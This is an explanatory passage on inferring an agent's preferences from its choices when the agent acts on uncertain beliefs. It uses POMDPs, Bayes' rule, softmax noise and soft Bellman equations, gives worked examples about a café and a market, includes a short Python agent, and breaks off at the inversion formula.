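# Inferring the preferences of an agent that acts on uncertain beliefs

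## Why inferring preferences from choices needs a model of beliefs

Preference inference means working out what an agent values from what it does. The agent can be a person, an animal or a machine, and the observer who draws the conclusions can be a person or a program. Economists infer preferences to forecast how households would respond to a tax rate their government has never tried. Cognitive scientists study how people infer one another's preferences in everyday life, and computer scientists build preference inference into recommendation systems and robots. The inference is difficult in all these fields because a choice depends on both what the agent wants and what it believes, and the observer sees neither directly.

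A woman leaves work hungry, walks past an open vegetarian café and continues towards a noodle shop that closed an hour ago. She may prefer noodles and not know that the shop has closed. Neither the preference nor the ignorance would explain her walk alone, because she would not head for a shop she knew was shut or walk past a café she liked better. Or she may have been on the phone and not paying attention, in which case the walk is poor evidence of her tastes. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) uses a similar street map and adds the possibility that the walker is taking a longer route to avoid a doughnut shop that would tempt her.

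### From values to choices

To weigh such explanations exactly, the observer needs a model of how an agent's values lead to actions. A state describes everything about the situation at one moment that matters to the choice, such as where the woman is standing and which restaurants are open. An action is something she can do in that state. Her utility function, written U(s, a), assigns a number to each pair of state s and action a, with higher numbers for pairs she values more. Some treatments assign the number to the outcome instead, which does not affect the argument.

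Agents often cannot be sure what an action will lead to, so the standard model assumes that they compare actions by expected utility, the average of the possible utilities weighted by their probabilities. *Modeling Agents with Probabilistic Programs*, an online textbook by Evans, Stuhlmüller, John Salvatier and Daniel Filan, gives the example of Tom, who is choosing between an Italian and a French restaurant. A bad meal has a utility of −10 for him, a good one 6 and a spectacular one 8. The Italian restaurant produces these with probabilities 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, so its expected utility is 0.2 × (−10) + 0.6 × 6 + 0.2 × 8 = 3.2. The French restaurant produces them with probabilities 0.05, 0.9 and 0.05, so its expected utility is 5.3. Tom therefore chooses the French restaurant, even though a spectacular meal is four times as likely at the Italian one.

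Tom's choice depends on the probabilities he believes. Suppose a friend has wrongly convinced him that the Italian kitchen never has a bad night, so he expects a good meal with probability 0.8 and a spectacular one with probability 0.2. The Italian restaurant now has an expected utility of 6.4, and Tom goes there. His tastes have not changed, but an observer who assumes his beliefs are accurate will conclude that they have.

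The same arithmetic applies to the woman on her way to the noodle shop. Suppose dinner at the café is worth 6 to her, or 4 if she finds the noodle shop shut and has to turn back and eat late. If u is the value she puts on noodles and p is the probability she gives to the shop being open, walking on has expected utility pu + 4(1 − p), which exceeds 6 when u is greater than 4 + 2/p. If she is certain that the shop is open, u only has to be above 6. At even odds it must be above 8, and if she thinks there is a one in ten chance that the shop is open, it must be above 24. She might therefore walk on because she mildly prefers noodles and is confident that the shop is open, or because she strongly prefers them and doubts that it is.

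Most choices also come in sequences, where each action changes what the agent can do next. The usual model for these is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, the actions available in each, a utility function, and a transition function that gives the probability of each next state. "Markov" means that those probabilities depend only on the present state and action, and not on how the agent got there. The expected utility of an action then has two parts, what the agent gets now and what it can expect afterwards:

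$$EU(s,a) = U(s,a) + \mathbb{E}\left[EU(s',a')\right]$$

Here s′ is the next state, a′ is the action the agent will take in it, and 𝔼 is the average over the possibilities. Many versions also multiply the second part by a discount factor between 0 and 1, so that later rewards count for less.

In the textbook's example of the formula, Bob has just left work and knows every street and restaurant nearby. A vegetarian meal is worth 3 to him, noodles 2 and doughnuts 1, and each step of walking subtracts 0.1. The vegetarian restaurant is seven steps away, for a total of 2.3. Noodles at five steps come to 1.5, and the nearest doughnuts at four steps to 0.6. Bob therefore walks to the vegetarian restaurant, although it is the farthest of the three. His policy gives the probability that he takes each action in every state, even the states he hopes never to reach, so it contains more than a plan in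 the everyday sense.

An agent in an MDP sees the state, so if the noodle shop is shut, the agent knows it is shut. This works for Bob, but it rules out the most natural account of the woman's walk. In *Action understanding as inverse planning*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) describe their model as the special case in which agents have complete perceptual access to their surroundings, so their beliefs are true. Economists often make a related assumption, rational expectations, under which the agent's beliefs about how the world changes match the true probabilities. Either assumption spares the observer from estimating beliefs. To drop them, the observer needs a model with hidden states, and the standard one is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP).

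### Running the model backwards

Planning goes from utilities and beliefs to actions. The observer faces the inverse problem of inferring the utilities from the actions. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning as the Algorithmic Basis for Theory of Mind* (2023), a review of the field, repeats an early statement of this problem: given measurements of an agent's behaviour over time, measurements of its sensory inputs "if needed", and a model of the environment if one is available, determine the reward function that the agent is optimising. (Reward is the term for utility in reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science in which machines learn by trial and error.) The sensory inputs are optional in this statement, but they matter a great deal for the woman in the street, because what her walk reveals depends on whether she could see the shop's dark windows from the café door.

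The inverse problem rarely has a single answer. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, identified as a key issue the large set of reward functions that make the same behaviour optimal. The most extreme member of the set is easy to find: if an agent values every outcome equally, then every action is optimal, and so indifference "explains" anything whatever. An observer therefore has to bring in some view of which explanations were plausible to begin with, and Bayes' rule is the standard way of combining that view with the evidence. In words, the probability of an explanation after an observation is proportional to its probability beforehand, multiplied by the probability that the explanation gave to the observation. As a formula, for an explanation h and an observed action a:

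$$P(h \mid a) = \frac{P(a \mid h)\,P(h)}{P(a)}$$

P(h) is the prior, P(a | h) the likelihood and P(h | a) the posterior. Dividing by P(a), the total probability of the action over all the explanations, makes the posteriors add up to one.

Suppose the observer thinks it equally likely, before the walk, that the woman prefers noodles or the café. If she prefers noodles, the observer gives a 60% chance that she believes the shop is open and a 40% chance that she knows it has closed. Suppose also that she does what is best by her own lights nine times in ten. (This fixed rate of slips stands in for the more usual softmax rule, under which costly mistakes are rarer than cheap ones.)

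| Explanation | Prior | Chance of walking past the café | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers noodles, believes the shop is open | 0.30 | 0.9 | 0.79 |
| Prefers noodles, knows the shop is closed | 0.20 | 0.1 | 0.06 |
| Prefers the café | 0.50 | 0.1 | 0.15 |

After one walk, the observer's confidence that she prefers noodles rises from 50% to 85%. A second observer sees the same walk but assumes that she knows everything about the street. If she did, she would stop at the café whether she preferred noodles or the café, and would walk past it only by a slip, one time in ten. The walk is therefore equally likely under either preference, and the second observer stays at 50%. This observer applies Bayes' rule correctly but learns nothing about her preference, because the model of the agent doesn't allow for false beliefs. If the model also ruled out slips, the observer would have to invent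 another preference, such as a fondness for long strolls, to explain the walk.

Agents can use Bayes' rule too. When the woman gets close enough to see the dark windows, she should lower her probability that the shop is open. The observer is then using the rule to reason about someone who is also using it, but she updates on what she sees of the street, while the observer updates on what she does.

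### Predicting, imitating and learning what someone values

People use models of an agent to predict what the agent will do next, to build a machine that acts like the agent, or to learn what the agent values. A model that works for one of these purposes may not work for another.

A record of past choices may be enough to predict behaviour in familiar conditions, but predicting it in conditions nobody has yet observed is harder. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) gives the example of Denmark, which has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars. The tax has varied so little that past sales are of little use for predicting what would happen if it fell. Gillingham and colleagues instead estimated Danish car owners' preferences and used them to simulate behaviour under other tax rates. They found that combining a lower tax on new cars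 with a higher one on petrol would leave most citizens better off, raise revenue and cut carbon dioxide emissions. Because they had estimated preferences, they could also work out who would gain, which they could not have done from a forecast of sales.

A program can imitate an agent without inferring its values. In behavioural cloning, the program learns from pairs of states and actions which action tends to go with which state, without assuming that the actions were good. Other imitation methods do infer a utility function, but only as a means of learning the behaviour. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) inferred a reward function from an expert in order to learn tasks such as driving, where it is hard to write down how a driver should trade off different goals. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2008) similarly uses a utility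 function to make a program's behaviour closely mimic the demonstrations. For these purposes, it matters little whether the function describes what the driver actually cares about, as long as the program drives as the driver would.

Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish cases in which learning the rewards is the goal in itself, as when a service tries to find out what its users like. In those cases, a perfect fit to behaviour is weaker evidence about the agent's rewards than it looks. Rawat and Rust point out that an observer can take the logarithm of how often an agent chooses each action in each state and call the result the agent's utility. These utilities fit the behaviour perfectly and make it appear optimal, but they generally differ from the agent's real utilities, and forecasts based on them can fail when the environment changes.

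Evans and colleagues illustrate the gap between predicting behavior and inferring preferences with someone who smokes every day but wishes to quit. In the textbook he is named Fred, and he has tried to stop several times, knows the health effects, and has learned from experience what the cravings are like. A model that predicts Fred will smoke tomorrow will be right nearly every day, and a machine that imitated him would smoke. But an observer who assumes that Fred does what he thinks best will conclude from the same record that he would rather smoke than not, and might recommend cigarettes to him.

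That observer cannot explain Fred's behavior by false beliefs, because Fred is well informed. The textbook rejects the explanation that his beliefs change briefly, so that for a few minutes he thinks a cigarette would be wonderful and afterwards he regrets it. A rational agent changes its beliefs in response to evidence, and a craving changes what Fred wants without giving him new information about the world. Random error is also a poor explanation, because the error recurs every day on schedule.

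The case against treating smoking as Fred's true preference rests on more than his talk of quitting. The textbook's smokers also put on nicotine patches and throw their cigarettes away, and those are choices too. An observer who takes the smoking at face value has to explain them away. To account for all of these choices, the observer needs a model of the planner, the procedure that turns Fred's utilities and beliefs into actions, and that model has to allow for systematic failure. Even then, someone must decide which of his conflicting choices reflect what he values and which reflect a weakness, because the choices alone don't determine that.

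### Where the approach comes from

Researchers in three disciplines arrived at the inverse problem largely independently. In economics, one example is *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines* (Rust, 1987), which studies how Harold Zurcher, who looked after the buses of Madison, Wisconsin, decided when to replace each engine. Rust used the case as a simple, concrete example of how a researcher could infer preferences from a series of decisions. Economists call this structural estimation, in contrast to "reduced-form" work, which summarises behaviour without inferring the motives behind it.

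Ng and Russell's 2000 paper introduced inverse reinforcement learning to computer science, both to help machines acquire skills from experts and to discover what a natural system, such as an animal, is optimising. Rawat and Rust show that economists and computer scientists ended up with much the same equations, even though their work had separate origins.

Baker and colleagues approached the problem from psychology. They begin with a woman who is walking down a street, suddenly stops, turns and runs the other way. An onlooker immediately thinks of possible reasons, such as that she changed her mind about where to go or had just finished an errand that nobody noticed. They proposed that people reach such explanations by inverse planning, which means using a rough model of how a sensible person pursues a goal to work backward from someone's actions to their goal.

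Evans and colleagues credit Baker and Tenenbaum (2014) and Panella and Gmytrasiewicz (2014) with inferring the preferences of agents who are unsure of the state of the world. In 2016, Evans and colleagues combined false beliefs with a planning bias, the tendency to make plans and later abandon them, so that an observer could consider both explanations for the same few steps down a street.

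## The agent: beliefs, observations and choice

The woman on her way to the noodle shop acts on some probability that the shop is open, and she can change that probability by looking. An MDP can represent neither her uncertainty nor the effect of looking, because it assumes that the agent sees the true state. Spaan, in a chapter on reinforcement learning, calls this a strong assumption. A small example shows how a POMDP does without it.

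An agent wants lunch. A nearby café is worth 4 to it. A market farther away is worth 10 if it is open, but if it is closed the agent has to walk back to the café, and lunch minus the wasted walk is worth 2. The agent cannot tell whether the market is open, but it can look down the road to see whether the market's light is on. The light is on 90% of the time when the market is open. It is also on 30% of the time when the market is closed, because the cleaners sometimes leave it on. Before looking, the agent thinks there is a 20% chance that the market is open.

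### The parts of the model

The textbook section *Partially Observable Decision Processes*, in *Artificial Intelligence: foundations of computational agents*, describes a POMDP as an MDP combined with a hidden Markov model. A hidden Markov model represents something that changes by chance and gives off noisy signals to an observer who cannot act. The MDP adds actions and utilities.

| Part | What it is | In the example |
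|---|---|---|
| States, S | The ways the world might be | Market open, market closed |
| Actions, A | What the agent can do | Go to the café, go to the market, look |
| Transition function, T(s, a, s′) | The probability that action a in state s leads to state s′ | The market stays as it is |
| Utility function, U(s, a) | How much the agent values action a in state s | 4 for the café, 10 or 2 for the market, 0 for looking |
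| Observations | What the agent might perceive | Light on, light off |
| Observation function, O(s′, a, o) | The probability of observation o after action a, if the state is now s′ | Light on: 0.9 if open, 0.3 if closed |
| Initial belief, b₀ | The agent's starting probability for each state | 0.2 for open, 0.8 for closed |

Strictly, the state should also include the agent's location. The online textbook by Evans, Stuhlmüller, Salvatier and Filan therefore splits each state into a part that the agent sees, such as its location, and a part that it doesn't, such as which restaurants are open. The example leaves location out because the agent gets lunch at the end of either trip.

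The utility function depends on the world, not on the agent's beliefs about it. A meal at an open market is worth 10 whether or not the agent expected it, and beliefs matter only because the agent uses them to weigh the possibilities. This is convenient, but it also assumes that people don't care about their beliefs for their own sake. Someone who enjoys hoping or hates not knowing does care, so the model in this form doesn't fit them.

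*Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) applied techniques from operations research to the problem of choosing well in such domains. Evans and colleagues cite it as the source for how their own agents plan under uncertainty.

### How observations change beliefs

After each action and observation, the agent works out a new belief in two steps. It first predicts what state the world is probably in now, given its old belief and what it has just done. It then corrects the prediction in the light of what it sees:

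$$b'(s') = \frac{O(s',a,o)\,\sum_{s} T(s,a,s')\,b(s)}{P(o \mid b,a)}$$

The sum is the predicted probability of state s′. The rest of the formula applies Bayes' rule, with this prediction as the prior and O(s′, a, o) as the likelihood.

In the example, looking doesn't change the market, so the predicted probability that it is open is still 0.2. The probability that the market is open and the light is on is 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18, and the probability that it is closed and the light is on is 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24. The agent therefore expects to see the light on with probability 0.42. If it does, its belief that the market is open rises to 0.18/0.42, or about 0.43. If the light is off, that belief falls to 0.02/0.58, or about 0.03.

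The prediction step matters when the world changes on its own. Suppose an open market has a one in ten chance of closing in any fifteen-minute period, and a closed one stays closed. An agent that saw the light and then stopped to chat would have to lower its belief that the market is open from 0.43 to 0.39 after fifteen minutes, and to about 0.23 after ninety minutes, without having seen anything new.

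The agent does not need to remember how it came to its belief. Suppose there is a second light with the same probabilities, and that the two lights come on independently of each other given whether the market is open. An agent that sees both lights on can update twice, from 0.2 to 0.43 and then to 0.69. It can also start again from 0.2 and use both observations at once, which gives 0.162/(0.162 + 0.072), again 0.69. Because of the Markov property, the past matters only for what it reveals about the present state, and the belief already contains all of that information. Statisticians call such a summary a sufficient statistic.

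After seeing a light, an agent that started at 0.2 will therefore act exactly like one with the same tastes that started at 0.43 and has seen nothing. An observer can learn their belief from their later choices, but not whether an agent started with it or reached it by seeing the light.

This holds only if the state includes everything relevant. For example, a second glance at the same light adds no new evidence, because if the cleaners left it on this morning, it will still be on. An agent that treats every glance as new evidence will become certain without good reason. To avoid this, the state would have to record whether the light is on as well as whether the market is open.

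The agent can also use only what it has seen so far. MIT's lecture slides *From HMMs to POMDPs to Bandits* explain that someone analysing a hidden Markov model afterwards can use later observations to revise earlier estimates, but an agent in the middle of a decision doesn't have those observations yet. An observer who reviews the agent's day may know that the market turned out to be closed. The agent did not know this when it set off, so the observer has to leave it out when reconstructing the agent's belief at that time.

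### Choosing with a belief, and the value of looking

If p is the agent's probability that the market is open, going there has an expected utility of 10p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + 8p. This exceeds the café's 4 when p is greater than 0.25. At p = 0.2 the market's expected utility is 3.6, so an agent that has to choose at once goes to the café. Seeing the light on raises the market's expected utility to 5.43, so the agent goes there, while seeing it off lowers the figure to 2.28 and the agent goes to the café.

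Looking before choosing is worth 0.6 to the agent. The light is on with probability 0.42, in which case the agent gets 5.43 on average, and off with probability 0.58, in which case it gets 4. The agent therefore gets 4.6 on average if it looks, and the best it can do without looking is 4.

The general form of this calculation is the Bellman equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman. Like the formula for expected utility in an MDP, it adds what the agent gets now to what it can expect afterwards, but here the agent takes the best action at each step and its belief replaces the state:

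$$V(b) = \max_a \Big[\sum_s b(s)\,U(s,a) + \gamma \sum_o P(o \mid b,a)\,V(b^{a,o})\Big]$$

The first sum is the immediate utility, averaged over the states the agent thinks possible. The second is the future value, averaged over what the agent might observe, where b^{a,o} is its belief after taking action a and observing o. The discount factor γ is 1 in the example because lunch is soon. A POMDP is thus an MDP whose states are beliefs. At a belief of 0.2, the expression in brackets equals 4 for the café, 3.6 for the market and 4.6 for looking, so the agent looks.

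After looking, the agent's belief will be 0.43 with probability 0.42 and 0.03 with probability 0.58, which averages to the 0.2 it started from. The agent gains from looking because it can act differently in the two cases. If it intended to go to the café whatever it saw, looking would have no value.

The value of looking therefore depends on what the agent already believes. The plan of looking and then going where the light points has an expected utility of 3.4 + 6p. This beats the café when p is above 0.1 and the market when p is below 0.7. Outside this range, the agent is too certain for one light to change its choice. Looking is worth most at p = 0.25, where the agent is indifferent between the café and the market and looking adds 0.9 to its expected utility.

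An exact agent can always ignore what it learns, so free information never makes it worse off. It will also give up utility to get information, up to the value of that information. If looking required a detour that lowered its utility by 0.3, the agent at 0.2 would still look. An observer who expected every step to bring the agent closer to a meal might conclude from the detour that the agent was wandering or that it liked something along the way.

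If the second light were available, the agent would check it only after seeing the first one on. If it saw the first one off, its belief would be 0.03, and would stay below 0.25 even if it then saw the second one on. If it saw the first one on, checking the second would be worth 0.54, because the agent would go back to the café if the second were off. Being able to check the second light raises the value of the whole plan from 4.60 to 4.83. An agent that looks twice on some days and once on others may be following a single plan.

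In some problems, the agent's actions change only its beliefs. In a bandit problem, the agent chooses among several slot machine arms with unknown payoffs, and pulling one doesn't affect what the arms will pay later. MIT's slides treat this as a POMDP in which the hidden state is the set of payoff probabilities. In their example, each arm pays 1 with a probability of 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9, and the agent initially considers these three values equally likely.

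Suppose such an agent also has an arm that it knows pays 1 with probability 0.55. With one pull left, it should choose the known arm, because the unknown one averages 0.5. With two pulls left, it should try the unknown arm first. If that arm pays, the agent's estimate for it rises to 0.71 and the agent pulls it again. If not, the agent switches to the known arm. This earns 1.13 on average, against 1.10 for pulling the known arm twice. The agent starts with the same preferences and beliefs in both cases, but with two pulls left it chooses the unknown arm first because it can use what it learns on the second pull.

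### Why exact planning becomes intractable

The example has only a few sensible plans. A longer problem has many more, because a plan has to specify what to do after every possible series of observations. With three actions and two possible observations at each step, there are three plans of one step, 27 of two, 2,187 of three, more than 14 million of four and about 600 trillion of five. A good algorithm can discard most of these early because another plan does at least as well at every belief, but in hard cases too many remain.

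The size of a belief also grows exponentially with the number of unknowns. Ten shops that may each be open or closed have 1,024 possible combinations, so a belief about them consists of 1,023 independent numbers. An agent that planned for every belief on a grid with N points for each of d numbers would have to consider on the order of N to the power d beliefs. Rawat and Rust describe the same growth in MDPs with several continuous variables, where it is known as the curse of dimensionality.

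Computer scientists have a formal result to the same effect. Solving a POMDP exactly is PSPACE-complete, as the tutorial *Decision-Making Under Partial Observability with POMDPs* (2025) notes, while solving an MDP is only P-complete. Problems in P can be solved in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Researchers believe, but have not proved, that PSPACE-complete problems cannot.

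Some POMDPs have compact solutions. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra's 1996 report, an earlier version of their paper, shows how to extract from some solutions a finite-memory controller that can act well without calculating a new belief each time. But according to the textbook, many POMDPs are easy to describe and still too hard to solve exactly. Any agent with limited time will meet some of them. The exact planner is therefore an idealised model of a person, which is reasonable for simple choices such as what to have for lunch but less reasonable for choosing a career.

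### The softmax rule

The exact agent always takes the action with the highest expected utility. People don't, and an observer who assumed that they did would have to treat a single odd choice as impossible. The usual remedy is the softmax rule, under which the agent chooses each action with a probability proportional to the exponential of α times its expected utility:

$$C(a;b) = \frac{e^{\alpha\,EU(b,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\alpha\,EU(b,a')}}$$

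Here EU(b, a) is the expected utility of taking action a at belief b, including the utility of what follows. When α is zero, the agent chooses at random, and as α grows, its behaviour approaches that of the exact agent. The table gives the probability that the agent goes to the market if it must now choose between the market and the café.

| Belief that the market is open | α = 0 | α = 1 | α = 3 | Exact agent |
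|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 (before looking) | 50% | 40% | 23% | 0% |
| 0.43 (light on) | 50% | 81% | 99% | 100% |
| 0.03 (light off) | 50% | 15% | 1% | 0% |

Before the agent looks, the market is only 0.4 worse than the café, so even a fairly careful agent often goes there. With the light off, the market is 1.7 worse, and the agent seldom goes there. The textbook compares a softmax agent to a person who takes inefficient routes when little is at stake but chooses more carefully when more is. Its example is Alice, a hiker who could be hurt falling down a steep hill. With a little softmax noise, she can still take the short path beside the drop, because stepping off would be so harmful that she almost never does it. If the path is wet and she may slip whatever she intends, she takes the long way round. Slipping is part of the transition function, so its probability doesn't depend on how badly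 a fall would hurt her.

The choice probabilities depend only on differences in expected utility, so adding the same amount to every option changes nothing. Doubling all the utilities and halving α also leaves the probabilities unchanged, so we can't tell from choices alone whether an agent has a strong preference and acts on it carelessly or has a weak one and acts on it with care. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) therefore follows the common practice of fixing the noise level at 1 and measuring utilities in those units.

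One drawback of the rule is that its predictions, and therefore the observer's inferences, depend on how the observer divides up the options. Suppose two equally good roads lead to the market and the observer counts them as separate actions. At a belief of 0.2 and with α at 1, the chance that the agent goes to the market rises from 40% to 57%, although the agent has no better reason to go there.

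### What the noise might be

Suppose that on two days out of five, an agent with α = 1 goes to the market without looking first. The softmax formula fits this behaviour but doesn't explain it.

The agent may make mistakes. The textbook introduces the rule this way, as a simple model of people who don't always choose what is best for them. On this reading, each unexpected trip to the market leaves the agent 0.4 worse off on average, and it would be better off if someone stopped it from going.

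In Rust's reading, from his work on dynamic choice, the agent makes no mistakes. Its utility for each action has a part that the observer can model and a part that only the agent knows, such as whether it feels like a walk today. It picks the best action given both parts, and its choices look random only to someone who can't see the second. Rawat and Rust explain that economists need something like this hidden part because an exact agent in an MDP almost always has a single best action in each state. A model without hidden tastes would therefore imply that everyone with the same utilities does the same thing in the same situation, which real data always contradict. On this reading, the agent that goes to the market gains by going, and stopping it would do harm.

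A third possibility is that the agent chooses to act randomly. Entropy measures how evenly an agent spreads probability over its actions. It is zero for an agent that always does the same thing and greatest for one that is equally likely to take any action. An agent that maximises expected utility plus 1/α times the entropy of its choices follows exactly the softmax rule. This can make good sense for a machine, and Rawat and Rust describe how Haarnoja and colleagues added entropy to a learning program's reward in 2017 so that it would keep trying every action. Rawat and Rust find it less clear why a person would care about the entropy of their own behaviour.

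A more natural source of the entropy term is the cost of information. Rawat and Rust cite Matějka and McKay (2015), who modelled an agent that decides how much to learn about its options before choosing. When entropy measures the cost of that information, the agent's best plan leaves some uncertainty unresolved, and its choices follow a softmax rule. Their model covers only a single decision. Extending it to a series of decisions would require the state to include the agent's beliefs about its options, which change as it learns.

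### When the agent counts its future choices

For a single decision, these explanations all give the same probabilities. They differ when the agent estimates the value of a later choice. The exact agent expects to take the best option, so it values a future choice at the utility of that option. This is the max in the Bellman equation, and a Bellman equation with this max is called "hard". An agent that knows it sometimes makes mistakes values a future choice at the average utility of its options, weighted by the probability that it will take each. Evans and colleagues' agents without biases work this way, since their expected utility includes their own noisy later choices.

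An agent with changing tastes expects to do better than that, because it will know its tastes when the time comes and can choose accordingly. If its tastes for the different actions are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer tail on the right, the value of a future choice is

$$V(b) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\log \sum_a e^{\alpha\,EU(b,a)}$$

Replacing the max with this gives the "soft" Bellman equation. The agent that likes entropy satisfies the same equation. In the example, with α at 1 and no chance to look, the agent's average utility over its choices is 3.84 and the entropy of those choices is 0.67. These add up to the soft value, 4.51. Under the taste interpretation, the 0.67 is the average pleasure the agent gets from following its mood.

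The table compares the value of several situations under the three rules, with α at 1.

| Situation | Hard value | Average, counting slips | Soft value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A street with one café, worth 4 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| The café and a snack bar worth 2 | 4.00 | 3.76 | 4.13 |
| Two cafés, each worth 4 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.69 |
| Gain from looking before choosing between café and market | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.27 |

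The exact agent doesn't care whether there is a snack bar next to the café. The agent that makes mistakes would prefer that there weren't, because it will sometimes eat there by mistake. The agent with changing tastes prefers to have the snack bar there, because on some days it will want a snack. A single softmax rule can approximate how all three would choose between the café and the snack bar, but they would have different preferences about which street to walk down.

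The three agents also value information differently. An agent that will partly follow its mood has less use for news about the market, so looking is worth only 0.27 to it. If looking carried a penalty of 0.4, it would be worthwhile for the other two agents but not for this one. An observer who saw the agent look despite that penalty and assumed soft values would have to suppose that it liked the market more than it does.

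These differences shrink as the noise decreases. Kang (2026) notes in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* that when α is 1, the soft value exceeds the hard one by at most the logarithm of the number of actions. For two actions this limit is 0.69, which the pair of equal cafés reaches. When α is 10, the limit is 0.07. But the gap grows with the length of the plan, because the agent counts a bonus at every future choice.

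### Two fields, one model

Economists' models of dynamic discrete choice, in which people choose repeatedly among a few options, usually rely on unobserved tastes, while maximum-entropy models in computer science use entropy instead. Kang proves that the two are the same model under standard assumptions, and the main steps are short. Let α be 1 and let v₁, v₂, … be the expected utilities of the actions.

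If tastes follow a Gumbel distribution, the probability that an option centred on v is below x is exp(−e^{−(x−v)}). The best of several options is below x only if all of them are, so its probability of being below x is the product of theirs. This product has the same form, with v replaced by log(e^{v₁} + e^{v₂} + …). The value of the best option therefore also follows a Gumbel distribution, and if the tastes average zero, its mean is that logarithm, called the soft value. A further integral shows that each option is the best one with its softmax probability.

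Now suppose the agent likes entropy instead, and chooses probabilities q₁, q₂ and so on to maximise its average utility plus entropy. At the maximum, a little more probability on any action must change the objective by the same amount. So vᵢ − log qᵢ is the same for every action, and each qᵢ is proportional to e^{vᵢ}. This is the softmax rule again, and substituting these probabilities into the objective gives the same logarithm.

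The two agents therefore agree on the value of the last decision and, working backward, on the value of every earlier one. For problems with no last decision, Kang uses the discount factor to show that the soft Bellman equation has only one solution. The agents behave identically, so an observer cannot tell which kind of agent produced a record of states and actions, however long it is. *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL* (2025) sets out the two groups of equations side by side and reaches the same conclusion.

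The result assumes that tastes are independent from one moment to the next, so fancying the market today doesn't make someone more likely to fancy it tomorrow. Rawat and Rust call this assumption restrictive and say that economists adopt it, like the Gumbel distribution, largely to keep the computation manageable. If a person's unseen tastes last for weeks, they will produce runs of similar choices that the entropy model will not reproduce. The theorem also assumes that the agent sees the state. It extends to POMDPs if beliefs replace states, but an observer doesn't have a record of the agent's beliefs.

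Much of the remaining difference is vocabulary. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the softmax policy is the multinomial logit model that Daniel McFadden developed in the 1970s for one-off choices. Economists call the soft value the inclusive value, the log-sum or "Emax" (short for expected maximum).

Transport researchers use a version called recursive logit, in which a traveller makes a softmax choice at every junction. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on route and activity choice, explains how it relates to the other versions. When each choice fully determines where the traveller goes next, softmax choices at each junction make the probability of a whole route proportional to the exponential of its total utility.

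The review warns that this shortcut needs care when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose an observer in the lunch example weights each complete history by its probability times the exponential of its utility. At a belief of 0.2, finding the market open gets a weight of 0.2 × e¹⁰, or about 4,400, while lunch at the café gets e⁴, or about 55. The model then predicts that the agent will go to the market 99% of the time, while the softmax rule gives 40%. The model is wrong because it treats the agent as if it could choose whether the market is open as well as where to go. Maximum causal entropy models avoid this by applying the entropy only to the agent's choices, given what it knows at each point.

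### The agent as a program

An agent of this kind can be written in a few lines of code. The textbook uses WebPPL, a programming language for probability models, for its agents, and a companion library, *webppl-agents*, includes ready-made MDP and POMDP agents. The Python program below implements such an agent for the café and the market.

```python
from math import exp

UTILITY = {"café":   {"open": 4,  "closed": 4},
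           "market": {"open": 10, "closed": 2}}
LIGHT_ON = {"open": 0.9, "closed": 0.3}

def update(belief, light):
    joint = {s: p * (LIGHT_ON[s] if light else 1 - LIGHT_ON[s])
             for s, p in belief.items()}
    total = sum(joint.values())
    return total, {s: j / total for s, j in joint.items()}

def act(belief, looks, alpha):
    options = ["café", "market"] + (["look"] if looks > 0 else [])
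    weight = {a: exp(alpha * expected_utility(belief, a, looks, alpha))
              for a in options}
    return {a: w / sum(weight.values()) for a, w in weight.items()}

def expected_utility(belief, action, looks, alpha):
    if action != "look":
        return sum(p * UTILITY[action][s] for s, p in belief.items())
    result = 0
    for light in (True, False):
        chance, new = update(belief, light)
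        for a, prob in act(new, looks - 1, alpha).items():
            result += chance * prob * expected_utility(new, a, looks - 1, alpha)
    return result
```

The function `update` is the belief update, and `act` is the softmax rule, which uses the expected utility of each option. The expected utility of looking depends on what the agent would do after each possible observation, so `expected_utility` calls `act` again with the new belief. The two functions call each other until no looks are left. For an agent with a belief of 0.2, one look and α at 1, the program gives probabilities of 46% for looking, 33% for the café and 22% for the market. With α at 10, the agent looks more than 99% of the time.

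The line that adds to `result` determines how the agent expects to act in the future, and the variants below require changing only that line. As written, it averages expected utility, so the agent expects to slip. If it took the highest expected utility instead, the agent would plan as though it would never slip again, even while slipping now. If it used the log-sum, the agent would be Rust's agent with changing tastes.

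The textbook's version instead draws an action at random and reweights the draw by the exponential of the action's expected utility, which makes choosing a form of Bayesian inference. It also stores results to avoid solving the same situation twice. In an MDP this keeps the running time manageable, because different paths often lead to the same state. It helps less in a POMDP, where different observations usually lead to different beliefs.

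The program does not specify whether the market is really open, so a simulation needs a second program for the world. This second program sets whether the market is open, turns the light on or off, and determines what the agent finds when it arrives. If the market is closed, an exact agent that looks first will still see a light three times in ten, walk to the market and have to come back. It has reasoned correctly from what it saw, but on those days it takes the same path as an agent that knew the market was closed and wanted the walk.

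## From observed actions back to beliefs and utilities

The program for the café and the market takes a utility function, a belief and a noise level, and returns the probability of each action. An observer who has watched the agent walk to the café wants to infer those three inputs. The observer can do this with Bayes' rule, by running the program on many candidate explanations and checking how probable the walk is under each one.

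### The inversion formula

A candidate explanation consists of a utility function U, a starting belief b₀ and a noise level α. Suppose for now that the observer knows everything the agent saw. After T actions, the posterior is

$$P(U,b_0,\alpha \mid a_{1:T},o_{1:T}) \;\propto\; P(U,b_0,\alpha)\,\prod_{t=1}^{T} C_{U,\alpha}(a_t;b_t)$$

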